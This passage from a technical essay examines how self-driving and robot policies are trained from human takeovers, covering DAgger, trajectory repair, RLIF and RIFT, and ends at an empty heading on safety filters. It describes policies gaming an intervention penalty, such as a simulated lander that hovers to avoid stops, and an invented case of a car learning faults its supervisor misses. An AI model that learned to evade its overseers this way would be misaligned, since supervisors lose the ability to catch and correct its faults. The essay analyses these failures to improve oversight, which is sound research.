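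It is unclear whether FSD was still steering after the driver overrode it. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* reported that the acceleration "disabled" FSD, but the NTSB wrote only that the driver "overrode" it. The two words can mean different things. Regulation 157, for example, defines an override as driver input that takes priority while the system is still active. The court documents allege that the car was supposed to turn left and that the steering wheel turned right, so it is unclear whether the driver or the software turned it. The NTSB has also not yet reported what the car displayed, whether it sounded a warning or whether emergency braking was triggered.

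By the end, continued steering would have made little difference. Tyres on a dry road can provide a sideways acceleration of perhaps 0.9 times gravity, or 8.8 metres per second squared. At 73 mph (32.6 metres per second) the tightest possible turn has a radius of

*v*² / *a* = 32.6² / 8.8 ≈ 121 metres

A turn at a residential junction has a radius closer to 10 metres. If FSD was still active, it was steering but no longer controlled the speed, and the car was going too fast to make the turn.

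A designer could make the car ignore a fully pressed accelerator when a wall is ahead. But drivers sometimes need full power to escape danger, and a system that overrules them because of a false reading could repeat a version of the 737 MAX's error. A narrower rule would apply only when the pedal is on the floor, the road ends and the speed is far above the limit, since it is hard to believe a driver would intend to accelerate in those conditions. This rule would still automatically override a human override, and it would have false alarms of its own.

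The Katy crash also shows that knowing a driver overrode the software reveals little about whether the override was a good decision. The car's log records the override just as it would if the driver had braked for a child. A developer who trained a driving model to copy every override would include this one as an example of what the car should have done.

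## Driving models trained to imitate human takeovers

A driving model that learns by imitation is trained to match recorded human driving. Once the model is on the road, takeovers supply more recordings from the situations it handles worst. But the log of a takeover also contains the model's mistake, and the human's correction may have come late.

### Errors that compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, worked out how badly plain copying can go. Suppose a policy makes an error with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations the expert also met. Once an error has carried it outside them, it may go on making errors until the end of the drive. Over *T* steps, the expected number of errors can reach

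*T*²ε

A model that makes ten decisions a second takes 600 steps in a minute. If it errs once in 10,000 steps and each error stays isolated, it makes 0.06 errors a minute. If errors lead to more errors, the formula allows up to 36. That is the worst case, and the number would be lower on most roads, but more data of the same kind doesn't remove the problem. When Ross and colleagues trained a policy to steer in a kart-racing game, more laps of human driving did not improve it. The laps were nearly identical and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy that ended up pressed against one stayed there.

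Their remedy was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The policy drives, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken, and the policy then trains on all the data collected so far. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track. With DAgger, errors grow roughly in proportion to *T* if the expert could recover quickly from any single mistake. If some mistakes can't be undone, the guarantee may be no better than for plain copying, so it matters how early a car's driver makes the correction.

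DAgger is awkward with a human expert in a moving car because the person has to keep steering even when the car is following the policy instead. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues argued in *HG-DAgger* (2018) that this feels like a lag in the controls and makes people steer worse. In their human-gated version, the person watches, takes over when the car enters a situation they judge unsafe, and keeps full control until handing it back. Only the person's actions during the recovery enter the training data.

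Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The policy trained by plain imitation had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. They cautioned that the test involved too little driving to be conclusive. They also noted that HG-DAgger does not suit tasks in which the expert cannot quickly recognise and react to danger. Unlike their expert, ordinary drivers who have come to trust the automation are often not waiting to intervene.

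### What a takeover log teaches

HG-DAgger discards the data from before the takeover, so the policy never copies the mistake but also learns nothing about what led to the takeover. Newer driving models make the log harder to divide, because a plan that begins before the takeover extends into the human's correction. Dropping these plans from the data would keep the model from copying its own drift, but it would also remove the seconds in which an earlier correction would have helped most.

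It is hard to measure how late people take over on the road, because nobody knows when the ideal correction would have begun. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) could estimate the delay in a simulator, where eight people supervised a robot through three manipulation tasks. A separately trained model estimated how promising each moment was. The robot's latest action looked about as good just before a takeover as at other times, but progress had stalled or reversed in the stretch leading up to the takeover. People therefore tended to take over at the end of a bad period, not at the beginning.

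The corrections were also worse than ordinary human demonstrations of the same tasks. Some clashed with the robot's own strategy, such as by grasping an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp from the right. The study used eight people and a simulated robot, so it is weak evidence about drivers, who may respond faster to a pedestrian stepping into the road than people do to a robot that is making no progress. But the finding is consistent with what one would expect from carmakers' logs.

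Many takeovers have nothing to do with danger. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier road study in which drivers labelled their own reasons for intervening. Most interventions were voluntary, such as taking a curve a little faster. In the logs that Ren and colleagues collected, 35.8 per cent of takeovers concerned navigation, 33.5 per cent lane changes and 22.3 per cent obstacle avoidance. A driver who takes over to catch an exit has a good reason, but the car's previous path may have been safe.

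### Moving the correction earlier

In November 2026, Ren and colleagues published the most direct attempt to repair such logs. They started with a model already running on production vehicles. It takes in seven camera views and laser scans, proposes 32 paths for the next six seconds, and follows the one it ranks highest until it replans a tenth of a second later. After filtering, they had 11,162 takeover segments with about four million usable frames.

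Their first step is to slide the driver's correction back in time. Let *p*(*s*) be the car's recorded position *s* seconds from now, measured from where it is now. To advance the correction by Δ seconds, the new path uses

*q*(*s*) = *p*(*s* + Δ) − *p*(Δ)

The first term is the position the car reached Δ seconds later, and the subtraction moves the whole path back so that it starts at the car. Ren and colleagues make five versions, with Δ set to 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds. They take the end of each path from later in the log, so they do not have to invent any driving.

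Take a car travelling at 10 metres per second towards an obstacle 35 metres ahead. The driver takes over after 2 seconds and steers left. The recording puts the car 1 metre to the left after 3.5 seconds, as it reaches the obstacle, and 2 metres to the left after 5 seconds. With Δ = 1.5, the new position at 3.5 seconds is

*q*(3.5) = *p*(5) − *p*(1.5) = (50, 2) − (15, 0) = (35, 2)

where the first number is metres forward and the second metres left. The car now begins to move left after half a second and passes the obstacle with 2 metres of sideways movement instead of 1.

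Shifting the driver's swerve 15 metres earlier works on a straight road, where it would have been just as good, but may not work on a bend, because the road does not shift with it. In two of the four scenes that Ren and colleagues illustrate, a right turn at night and a curved ramp, some shifted paths leave the drivable area. The researchers discard a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second or its heading by more than 30 degrees. This removes abrupt jumps but does not check whether the path stays within the drivable area.

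The method needs alternative paths and a way to choose between them. For each moment, the candidates are the deployed model's 32 paths, three randomly stretched or squeezed copies of each, the five shifted corrections and the original recording, for a total of 134. A second neural network, the trajectory scorer, rates every candidate based on the scene.

The scorer learns from two signals. The first teaches it to give the highest score to the candidate closest to what the car really did. This signal counts fully for ordinary driving and for the human driving after a takeover, but at only a tenth of its weight in the six seconds before one. In those seconds a second signal applies, which pushes the recorded path's score *s* below *m*, an average of the alternatives' scores. The penalty is

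log(1 + *e*<sup>*s* − *m*</sup>)

A recorded path that scores 2 points above the average receives a penalty of 2.13, and one that scores 2 points below receives a penalty of 0.13. The penalty reflects only that the recorded path led to a takeover. It doesn't show which alternative was better, since nobody drove any of them.

Finally, Ren and colleagues use the scorer, which never runs in the car, to edit the training targets. They replace a recorded path only if a takeover follows within six seconds and the best candidate path scores more than 0.1 points higher. They then retrain only the part of the driving model that proposes and ranks paths.

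### Results in replayed traffic

To test the retrained model, Ren and colleagues rebuilt scenes from takeover logs kept out of training. The simulator moves the car according to the model's plans and renders what its sensors would pick up from the new position. The test is therefore closed-loop, meaning that the model's driving affects the situations it faces next. A run succeeds if it passes automated checks, mainly for collisions with vehicles, obstacles and kerbs. The table gives success rates, and the number of runs in each scene can be calculated from the published percentages.

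| Scene | Runs | Deployed model | Direct imitation of the logs | Repaired targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Bypassing an obstacle with traffic oncoming | 49 | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Left turn across traffic | 47 | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
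| All | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

Direct imitation helped overall, but it did worse than the deployed model when another vehicle cut in and when the car had to bypass an obstacle, as one would expect if the model had learned to respond late. These differences are small, at five of 245 cut-in runs and one of 49 bypass runs. Even if imitation had made five cut-in runs worse and none better, a split that lopsided would arise by chance about one time in sixteen.

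The comparison between the two retrained models is better evidence that unrepaired targets do harm. Both used the same takeovers, starting model and amount of training, but the model trained on repaired targets succeeded in 37 more runs. Nineteen of those were cut-ins, where a second's delay in braking can decide the outcome. In one rebuilt scene with a pedestrian, the deployed model braked at about 2.5 metres per second squared and hit the person. The retrained model braked earlier and harder, at about 3.8, and stopped in time.

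None of the alternatives tested did as well overall. Choosing targets only from the model's own 32 paths gave 73.42 per cent, and choosing them with hand-written rules gave 75.13. Smoothing the recorded paths with a conventional optimiser gave 71.89, only slightly above the deployed model, although it won by one run in tests with oncoming traffic. The closest alternative, at 77.34 per cent, trained the driving model directly to get high ratings from the scorer. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model's paths then moved away from those the scorer had been trained to rate.

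The researchers also removed parts of their method one at a time. The full method scores slightly differently in these tests, between 81.39 and 81.48 per cent, because the set of valid runs changed.

- With only the half-second shift, success was 75.25 per cent. Shifts of up to 1.5 seconds gave 75.93, and shifts of up to 2.5 seconds gave 81.48.
- Without the stretched and squeezed copies of the model's paths, success fell to 73.23 per cent. With five copies of each instead of three, it was 78.62.
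- Without the penalty on paths that led to takeovers, success was 77.16 per cent. Replacing that penalty with one that treated the recorded path as the preferred choice lowered it to 76.31.
- When the scorer could replace a target whenever it found a better one, it replaced 77.87 per cent of those in the six seconds before takeovers, against 34.39 per cent under the restricted rule. Success fell to 79.36 per cent.

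Nearly all the benefit of shifting appears with the two longest shifts. Drivers may typically correct about two seconds late, but the pattern may also be partly luck, since Ren and colleagues give one figure per setting and don't report how much results would vary across repeated training runs. The uneven effect of adding more copies is another reason for caution. The last result is easier to interpret, because an error-prone scorer does more damage when it can edit more freely.

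The scorer makes mistakes. On ordinary expert driving, the path it chose was on average 1.56 metres from the expert's over six seconds, while the best available candidate was 0.33 metres away.

Unnecessary takeovers remain a weak point because the scorer has no label for whether a takeover was justified. Every takeover counts against the path that preceded it, even if that path was sound. The 0.1-point margin keeps some sound paths as targets, but Ren and colleagues do not report separately how many.

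Their own test suggests that the problem could be large. Every scene came from a takeover log, yet the deployed model got through 71 per cent of them without human help. The rebuilt runs may have unfolded differently from the real ones, but most of these takeovers probably did not prevent a crash. Some drivers may have had other reasons to take over that a collision check misses, such as a wrong turn.

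The simulated traffic also limits the results because the other vehicles repeat their logged movements whatever the car does. If the retrained model brakes earlier than the original car did, the vehicle behind does not slow down and may run into it, which would make the model look worse than it is. The model could also look better than it is, because no driver in replayed traffic is confused by an early swerve or takes advantage of a hesitant car. The scenes also provide little evidence about the hours of driving in which nobody took over, where a more cautious model might brake for no reason. A road trial that compared takeover rates before and after retraining would address more of these problems than a larger simulation.

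### Down-weighting the seconds before a takeover

Shifting the correction supplies a new answer for the pre-takeover segment. A more modest approach is to trust the old answer less. *Sirius*, a system for robot arms by Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, sorts its data into human demonstrations, ordinary robot actions, human interventions and the robot actions just before an intervention. Training then maximises

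Σ *w* log π(*a* | *s*)

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy chooses the recorded action *a* in situation *s*, and *w* is the weight of that kind of data. Interventions get a high weight and the actions before them a low one. In two simulated and two real tasks, Sirius beat the best earlier methods by 8 per cent in simulation and 27 per cent on real robots.

Giving a mistake a weight near zero means the policy is not taught to repeat it, but also is not shown what to do instead. The policy has to generalise from the human's correction that follows. That may be enough for a robot that can pause over a misplaced part, but it is less likely to be enough for a moving car.

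In a later comparison, *ARMADA* (2025), a system in which robots detect their own failures, reduced its rate of human intervention by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. ARMADA also started with a higher rate, which left more room for a reduction.

Expert Intervention Learning, a method by Spencer and colleagues, goes further and marks the segment as bad. As Schwager and colleagues describe it, the bad period runs from shortly before the expert steps in until shortly before they hand back control. It includes most of the rescue, on the reasoning that a car being steered away from a kerb is still somewhere it should not have been. Like methods that treat a takeover as a negative reward, Expert Intervention Learning discourages these situations. It also reinforces those in which the expert let the policy carry on.

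Treating inaction as approval lets a model learn from the moments when nobody intervenes, which are far more common than takeovers. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) build on this idea in *MILE* by modelling when people step in, and report that a handful of interventions can then be enough to learn a policy. But inaction signals approval only if the person is watching. In the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA analysed, many drivers did nothing although the hazard had been visible for five seconds or more. A method that treated their inaction as approval would reinforce driving towards hazards such as a parked fire engine.

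### Comparing actions and adding words

Two studies that share some authors replace the human driver with a rule-based expert program that has perfect knowledge of the simulated traffic. In both, the expert runs alongside the driving model and takes over under certain conditions. In *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the expert takes over for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs from the model's by more than a set amount.

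TakeAD first copies the expert, as DAgger does. It then trains on pairs, raising the probability of the expert's action relative to the one the model would have chosen. It adds this second step because copying makes the right action more likely but doesn't do enough to suppress the wrong one. The model's driving score, which combines progress along the route with infractions, started at 61.82. Copying alone raised it to 63.64, the paired training alone to 63.44, and the two together to 65.85. Four rounds of fresh takeovers and retraining brought it to 71.39, after which it stopped improving.

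In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao and colleagues propose TakeVLA, a method that trains a driving model on the segment before a takeover. The model writes a short instruction with a reason before it plans a path. The last second before a takeover has no expert driving to copy, so Gao and colleagues provide a target for the instruction but not for the path. For example, they replace a milder label about slowing down with "Stop now to avoid a collision." Because the model has learned to drive according to what it writes, a more urgent instruction should make it brake sooner.

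They measured safety margins by time to collision, the number of seconds until the car would hit a road user ahead if neither changed speed. It averaged 7.23 seconds for the original model and 7.53 after training on the takeovers with the sharper wording. Adding the second before each takeover raised it to 7.99. The share of routes completed without a violation barely changed, from 68.04 to 68.35 per cent, so the extra second of training data increased the average time to collision more than it prevented failures. The average also doesn't show how close the closest calls were, and those matter most.

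Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of takeover data. Results were best when it made up a fifth of the training samples and worst when it made up all of them. Takeovers happen at unusual moments, so a model trained only on them loses the ability to drive normally.

Neither study can show how well its method copes with late human takeovers, because both use a program that runs in parallel as the expert. The program is never distracted, and the researchers set its delays. TakeVLA's expert, for example, waits until a collision is one second away. Nor do these programs take over out of impatience, although TakeAD's steering rule could trigger a takeover where two different lines through a bend were equally safe.

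### Learning the wrong reason

A takeover log records what the driver did but not why. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, found one way this can make training fail entirely. They leave a robot's main model unchanged and train a small add-on to supply the difference between the operator's action and the model's. If the model would move a plug 2 millimetres left and the operator moves it 5, the add-on should learn to contribute 3.

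Guo and colleagues prove that if the add-on can see the model's intended action, its task becomes equivalent to copying the operator from scratch. The add-on can subtract the 2 millimetres it receives as input, and must then produce the whole 5 by itself. A small network trained on a few takeovers can't do that well, and the main model's skill is wasted. More data of the same kind does not remove this shortcut.

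They fix this by hiding the model's action from the add-on, so that it has to infer the reason for the correction from the scene. In a real socket-insertion task, two hours of human data raised the success rate from 10.0 to 53.3 per cent, better than HG-DAgger achieved.

### Corrections from ordinary drivers

In a February 2026 study, Schwager and colleagues tested takeover learning with 43 regular users of driver assistance, who drove a simulated country road with a system that controls only speed. After each drive, the system adjusted its planned speed wherever the driver had intervened. This is simpler than training a neural network, because engineers wrote the adjustment rule and only the stored speeds came from the driver.

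The rule assumes that drivers react late and then overdo it. It first stretches each pedal intervention backwards along the road. If the intervention ended at distance *d*<sub>n</sub>, a point at distance *d* moves to

*d*′ = *d* − 0.5(*d*<sub>n</sub> − *d*)

If a driver pressed the accelerator between 100 and 160 metres, the system would start the speed change at 70 metres on the next drive. The starting point can move by no more than the distance the car covers in three seconds, and by less near sharp bends. The rule then averages the driver's speed with the speed the system had planned. If the system had planned 70 km/h and the driver went at 80, the next drive would aim for about 75.

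Drivers intervened during 54.68 per cent of their time with the ordinary system and 22.97 per cent with the adaptive one. They rated their satisfaction with the adaptive system at 4.27 out of 5, against 3.69 for the ordinary one. Everyone drove the ordinary system first, so some of the change may come from practice. Much of it also came from the fact that the adaptive system stored a set speed that drivers otherwise had to re-enter on each drive. Pedal interventions, where the stretching and averaging apply, fell from 22.32 to 12.04 per cent of the time. Schwager and colleagues did not test a version that copied the driver's speed unchanged, so we can't tell from the study how much the two corrections contributed.

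The system learned from every intervention, including accidental ones. When drivers pressed a pedal by mistake, the system repeated the error on the next drive, and they said that getting it to unlearn the error was difficult and irritating. Schwager and colleagues suggest classifying the reason for each intervention and learning only from those a driver repeats in the same place.

Participants most often complained that the car gave no explanation for its behaviour. It might show a limit and a set speed of 70 km/h while driving faster or slower because of something the driver had done on an earlier trip. For this reason, some participants who preferred the new speeds still rated the old system better overall. These participants had at least made the corrections themselves, whereas the driver of a car retrained on a whole fleet's takeovers would be subject to corrections made by strangers.

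## Robots and cars trained with takeovers as a penalty

Developers can also train a policy by taking away reward whenever a person takes over. This training is meant to teach the policy to avoid interruption, which a safely interruptible system must not learn to do. Experiments have begun to show when such a policy gets better at its task and when it only finds other ways to avoid takeovers.

### From ended runs to negative rewards

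In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a small electric car to follow a 250-metre stretch of private road at up to 10 km/h, using one camera. The car earned reward for forward speed, and a run ended when the safety driver took over. The car then lost the reward it would have earned by driving on, but the takeover itself carried no negative reward.

The discount factor of 0.9 per step limits how much reward the car loses in a takeover. If each step of driving earns 1 point, driving forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points, so a takeover loses the car at most about ten steps' worth of reward. A parked car would avoid this loss but earn no points.

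After 11 training runs, which took about 15 minutes, the best version drove the whole road without a takeover. A car that drove straight at a constant speed needed 11 takeovers. But Kendall and colleagues warned that an agent trained this way may avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain, which cross oncoming traffic. They also noted that takeovers become rarer as the policy improves, which weakens the training signal.

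Some of their runs ended for reasons other than bad driving, often because another driver wanted to use the road. The safety driver could then choose "undo", which discarded the run and restored the model to its earlier state. Ren and colleagues' method has no equivalent option.

RLIF, the method of Luo and colleagues, uses only the penalty of −1 on the step before a takeover, with no reward for forward speed. This suits tasks such as unfolding a cloth, where progress is hard to express as a formula.

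### What RLIF assumes about people

RLIF does not require the person to be good at the task, only to be good at noticing when the policy is doing it badly. Luo and colleagues express this with a quantity *Q*, the total future reward that an action should lead to by the person's standard of judgement:

probability of takeover = β if *Q*(person's action) > *Q*(policy's action) + δ; otherwise 1 − β

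Here δ is the person's tolerance for slightly worse actions. In the simulations β was typically 0.95, so the simulated person missed 5 per cent of bad actions and interrupted 5 per cent of acceptable ones.

If β is above one half in every situation, Luo and colleagues can limit how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible one. They also assume that the person would have no reason to interrupt their own actions or those of a policy that meets their standard. Let *V*\* be the value of the best policy, *V*<sub>exp</sub> the value of the person's own performance and *V*<sub>ref</sub> the value of the standard they judge by. The shortfall is then at most

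min(*V*\* − *V*<sub>ref</sub>, *V*\* − *V*<sub>exp</sub>) + δε/(1 − γ)

where ε measures how often the policy's actions differ from the person's or the standard's, and γ is the discount factor. As an invented example, suppose the best policy scores 100, the driver's own driving 70 and the standard they judge by 95. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 2.5, so the policy falls at most 7.5 points short. The corresponding limit for copying the driver is 32.5, because it depends on how well the driver drives.

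The simulations support this distinction between acting well and judging well. In a walking task, the program that intervened scored about 20 on a scale where a reference expert scores 100. RLIF still reached 103, while HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections, reached 12. When Luo and colleagues based the timing of interventions on much poorer judgement, RLIF's score fell to 34, and with random timing it fell to 19. But when a strong program intervened, RLIF scored 107 even with random timing, so it probably learned partly from the good actions in the training data.

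A human operator supervised the tests on a real robot arm. After about 20 minutes of training, the arm fitted a peg into a tight hole in all 20 trials, though this result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent. The arm also unfolded a cloth in 19 of 20 trials.

### Penalties in recent systems

In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach on campus roads at Tianjin University. When the driver overrode the vehicle, their method assigned a value of −1 to the policy's action and +1 to the driver's. Training then spread those values to moments when nobody intervened. The vehicle had no other reward.

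At first the vehicle drove almost at random and the driver took over often. The takeover rate dropped between 10,000 and 40,000 steps, then jumped at around 50,000, when the researchers introduced more complex traffic with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By 60,000 steps the rate was falling again. By 80,000 steps, a little over two hours at ten steps per second, the vehicle could complete the route without help.

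The jump does not necessarily mean that the policy got worse, because the driving had become harder. Likewise, easier traffic could explain part of a fall in takeovers. Li and colleagues plot the takeover rate but give no percentages in their text. They describe only one real-world training run, though the vehicle also handled a second route it had not trained on.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, try to get more from each takeover. Before the policy acts, a display shows the supervisor where the car would go over the next second if it kept repeating its chosen action. If the supervisor takes over, the method records that their action was better than the policy's, both at that moment and at several predicted moments that the car never reached. For each such pair, training reduces

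−log σ(β log π(*a*<sup>+</sup> | *s*) − β log π(*a*<sup>−</sup> | *s*))

where *a*<sup>+</sup> is the supervisor's action, *a*<sup>−</sup> the policy's, π(*a* | *s*) the probability that the policy chooses *a* in situation *s*, and β a scaling constant unrelated to RLIF's. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the supervisor's action becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The method also copies the supervisor's actions directly.

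After 10,000 training steps in a driving simulator, with human supervisors in control for 29 per cent of them, the policy completed 76 per cent of test drives. The best earlier method completed 46 per cent, with people in control for 49 per cent of the steps. In separate tests with a program as supervisor, results were best when each takeover applied to four predicted steps. When it applied to more, the correction no longer suited the predicted situation.

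Cai and colleagues have not tested the method on a real vehicle, and they assume that the supervisor always knows and demonstrates the best correction. A one-second forecast can reveal an imminent collision, but it would be little help in detecting a fault that develops over ten seconds.

### A second agent that decides when to intervene

Because human supervision is expensive, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, October 2026) gives most of the job of supervising a robot arm to software. A second agent repeatedly chooses among three controllers: the policy that is learning the task, one that steers the arm back to a demonstrated path, and one that runs a structured program for the task. A person can still override all of them for safety.

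The penalty for intervening applies to the second agent, which earns the task reward minus a penalty for each call for assistance and another for long-running actions. The learning policy trains on task reward and on data from the assisted steps, so it has no direct incentive to avoid takeovers, but the second agent has a small incentive to withhold help. In their survey of robotics, Gao and colleagues note that fewer interventions may cut costs, but withholding necessary assistance can undermine safety or prevent the robot from completing its task.

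Across five real tasks, UniIntervene++ succeeded 89.67 per cent of the time on average, compared with 83.67 per cent for HIL-SERL, which relies on a human operator for corrections. People controlled 0.77 per cent of the training steps with UniIntervene++ and 54.03 per cent with HIL-SERL. However, people and automated assistance together controlled 56.04 per cent of the steps with UniIntervene++, so its learning policy was overridden about as often as HIL-SERL's, but nearly always by software.

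Lin and colleagues provide better evidence of learning than the fall in human takeovers. During training, the second agent must periodically leave the policy unassisted for a set number of steps. It lengthens these periods after the policy passes repeatedly and shortens them if the arm strays too far from the demonstrated path or a person has to step in for safety. The researchers also tested the policy separately at several points in training. In a ring-moving task, the policy's success rate rose from zero to 88.33 per cent while its share of control rose from 35.78 to 90.51 per cent.

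### A lander that avoided the ground

A system can learn to avoid takeovers without learning to do its job. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), a supervisor program stopped a simulated spacecraft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. Trained with RLIF, the craft learned to avoid these stops by staying away from the ground, and so did not land.

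This happens because many different policies may cause no interventions. RLIF gives all of them the same score, apart from a small bonus that many reinforcement learning methods give for varied actions. If a supervisor stopped every action that differed from an expert's, only the expert's policy would avoid interventions. But a supervisor who objects only to fast descents near the ground may never intervene in either hovering or landing, so both would get the same score.

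Pronovost and colleagues break the tie with an existing policy that already has some idea of the task. Their method, RIFT, maximises

−φ − ω × (difference from the existing policy)

at each step, where φ is the probability of an intervention and ω is a small weight. If the existing policy tends towards landing, that tendency decides between hovering and landing, and with RIFT the craft landed. When the researchers supplied an existing policy that had learned only to avoid interventions, RIFT barely changed its success rate of nearly 50 per cent.

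The experiments also included a supervisor that reacted a fixed number of steps late. RLIF's performance got worse, while RIFT's held up. A late intervention makes it harder to work out which action was at fault, so it is less useful to a learner that has nothing else to learn from. All the supervisors in these experiments were programs.

### Faults that a supervisor tends to miss

Hovering is easy to spot, but a policy could do more damage by learning a fault that its supervisor usually misses. The following example uses invented numbers.

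A car must pass a row of parked vans, and its safety driver catches 90 per cent of abrupt faults, such as a late swerve, but only 20 per cent of slow ones, such as a gradual drift towards the vans' doors. The driver is also impatient. When the car waits for a gap and then passes safely, the driver takes over 30 per cent of the time. If each takeover costs 1 point and nothing else counts, the average scores are:

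- −0.9 for the late swerve
- −0.2 for the slow drift
- −0.3 for the safe pass

The slow drift scores best, although the driver misses 80 per cent of such drifts. The policy can learn this without understanding the driver's attention, because training reinforces whatever is penalised less. If the driver never took over unnecessarily, the safe pass would score best, at 0. The slow fault would still be penalised less than the abrupt one, which matters if the policy has not yet found the safe pass or if waiting reduces some other reward.

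RLIF's guarantee does not cover this driver, who responds to slow faults well under half the time. Real supervisors probably also respond to such faults somewhat less often than the model assumes, as the drivers in NHTSA's Autopilot files did.

Experiments have confirmed only part of the worry. In simulation, a learner has avoided interventions by not doing its task, and poorly timed interventions have made policies worse. None of these studies reports a car or robot that learned to favour faults its supervisor misses. The car that avoids right turns is also only a prediction, because Kendall and colleagues tested lane following. A direct test would train two groups of policies in simulation. One group would have a supervisor who catches all faults equally often, and the other would have a supervisor who misses slow faults. Researchers would then count each group's faults in a complete log.

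### Adding task rewards, demonstrations and checks

Many designers avoid relying on the penalty alone. *UniIntervene* (2026), the predecessor of UniIntervene++, combines a task reward with a penalty for each step of human intervention. In *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm earns 10 points for success and loses 2 for failure. Each penalized intervention subtracts 0.05 from the reward for the step before it, 0.03 from the step before that and 0.018 from the one before that. Only the first two interventions in an attempt are penalized, so the penalties total less than 0.2.

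With these numbers, hovering would be a bad strategy. The discount factor is 0.97 and the arm acts seven times a second, so a success five seconds away is still worth about 3.4 points. Hovering would give that up to save at most 0.2 points.

The arm in Iavorskaia and colleagues' study also copies human demonstrations and corrections. On the easiest task, fitting a peg into a hole, this copying raised the success rate more than the penalty did. The full method reached 100 per cent success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, it reached 92 per cent after 30 minutes and still needed regular help. Without the copying, it reached only 20 per cent.

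A task reward helps only if the check behind it detects the harm. In another of the researchers' tasks, the arm had to insert a lid into an opening one edge first. HIL-SERL did this in 84 per cent of attempts. In the rest, it pushed the lid straight through, which could damage the parts. A check that also accepted those attempts would have recorded a success rate of 100 per cent.

The same applies to the parked vans. If the only task reward is for arriving, a car that drifts close to the doors still earns it. But suppose someone measures the clearance afterwards, detects 95 per cent of slow drifts and of late swerves, and deducts another point for each one detected. The slow drift then scores −1.15 on average, the late swerve −1.85 and the safe pass still −0.3, so the safe pass scores highest even with the impatient driver.

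To handle inconsistent supervisors, *GAINS* (2026) estimates the full range of outcomes for each action, then chooses actions by their worse outcomes instead of their average. In its experiments this improved training efficiency and reduced unsafe exploration. With the parked vans, though, a learner that used only the worst tenth of outcomes would score all three manoeuvres as ending in a takeover. It would no longer favour the drift, but would have no reason to choose the safe pass either.

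### What a falling takeover rate can mean

Companies that test self-driving cars have published disengagement counts, often as the distance driven per disengagement, and readers tend to treat a longer distance as progress. A simple formula shows what the count contains:

takeovers = (faults × share of faults caught) + unnecessary takeovers

The number of disengagements can fall because the system makes fewer mistakes, but also because the roads are easier, the safety driver is less attentive or more trusting, or the company has told drivers to wait longer before stepping in. The company may also change which disengagements it counts. It can have good reasons for leaving some out, as with the "undo" command, but outsiders cannot judge the exclusions from the total.

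The takeover count becomes even less reliable when takeovers are also the training signal. Suppose a car makes 100 abrupt faults in 1,000 trips. At the invented catch rates, the driver takes over 90 times and misses 10 faults. After training, the car makes 100 slow faults instead, so the driver takes over 20 times and misses 80. Takeovers have fallen by 78 per cent, but missed faults have risen eightfold.

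Another version of Kendall and colleagues' car averaged 143 metres per disengagement, but it had only one disengagement. One disengagement in a test is consistent with a long-run average of about 0.03 to 5.6 per test, and none is consistent with an average of up to about 3.7. We therefore cannot tell from this test whether that version was worse than the one that had no disengagements, although both clearly did better than driving straight ahead.

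To interpret a takeover rate, an evaluator needs to estimate how many faults the supervisor misses. The evaluator can review a random sample of the driving in which nobody took over, or plant known faults in a simulator or on a closed track and record how many the supervisor catches. In the invented example, 90 takeovers divided by a catch rate of 0.9 gives 100 faults, and 20 takeovers divided by a catch rate of 0.2 also gives 100, so the car has not improved.

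## Agents that come to depend on being corrected

If a policy is not penalized for being corrected and the corrections always turn out well, nothing in training reduces its dependence on them. The clearest evidence comes from safety filters, which correct a machine more often and more consistently than a person could.

A safety filter sits between a policy and the motors. At each step the policy proposes an action, the filter checks whether it would lead to danger, and the machine carries out either the proposal or a safe substitute. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that a filter can also act beforehand, by giving the policy a list of safe actions to choose from.

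One common kind of filter tracks a margin *h*, such as a robot's distance from a wall, and requires

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

The margin may therefore shrink no faster than α times its current size. If α is 1 per second, a robot 2 metres from the wall may approach at up to 2 metres per second, and a robot half a metre away at up to 0.5. If the policy always proposes 2 metres per second, the filter slows the robot smoothly so that it never touches the wall, but with the filter off the robot hits the wall at 2 metres per second.

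### Why the policy does not learn to slow down

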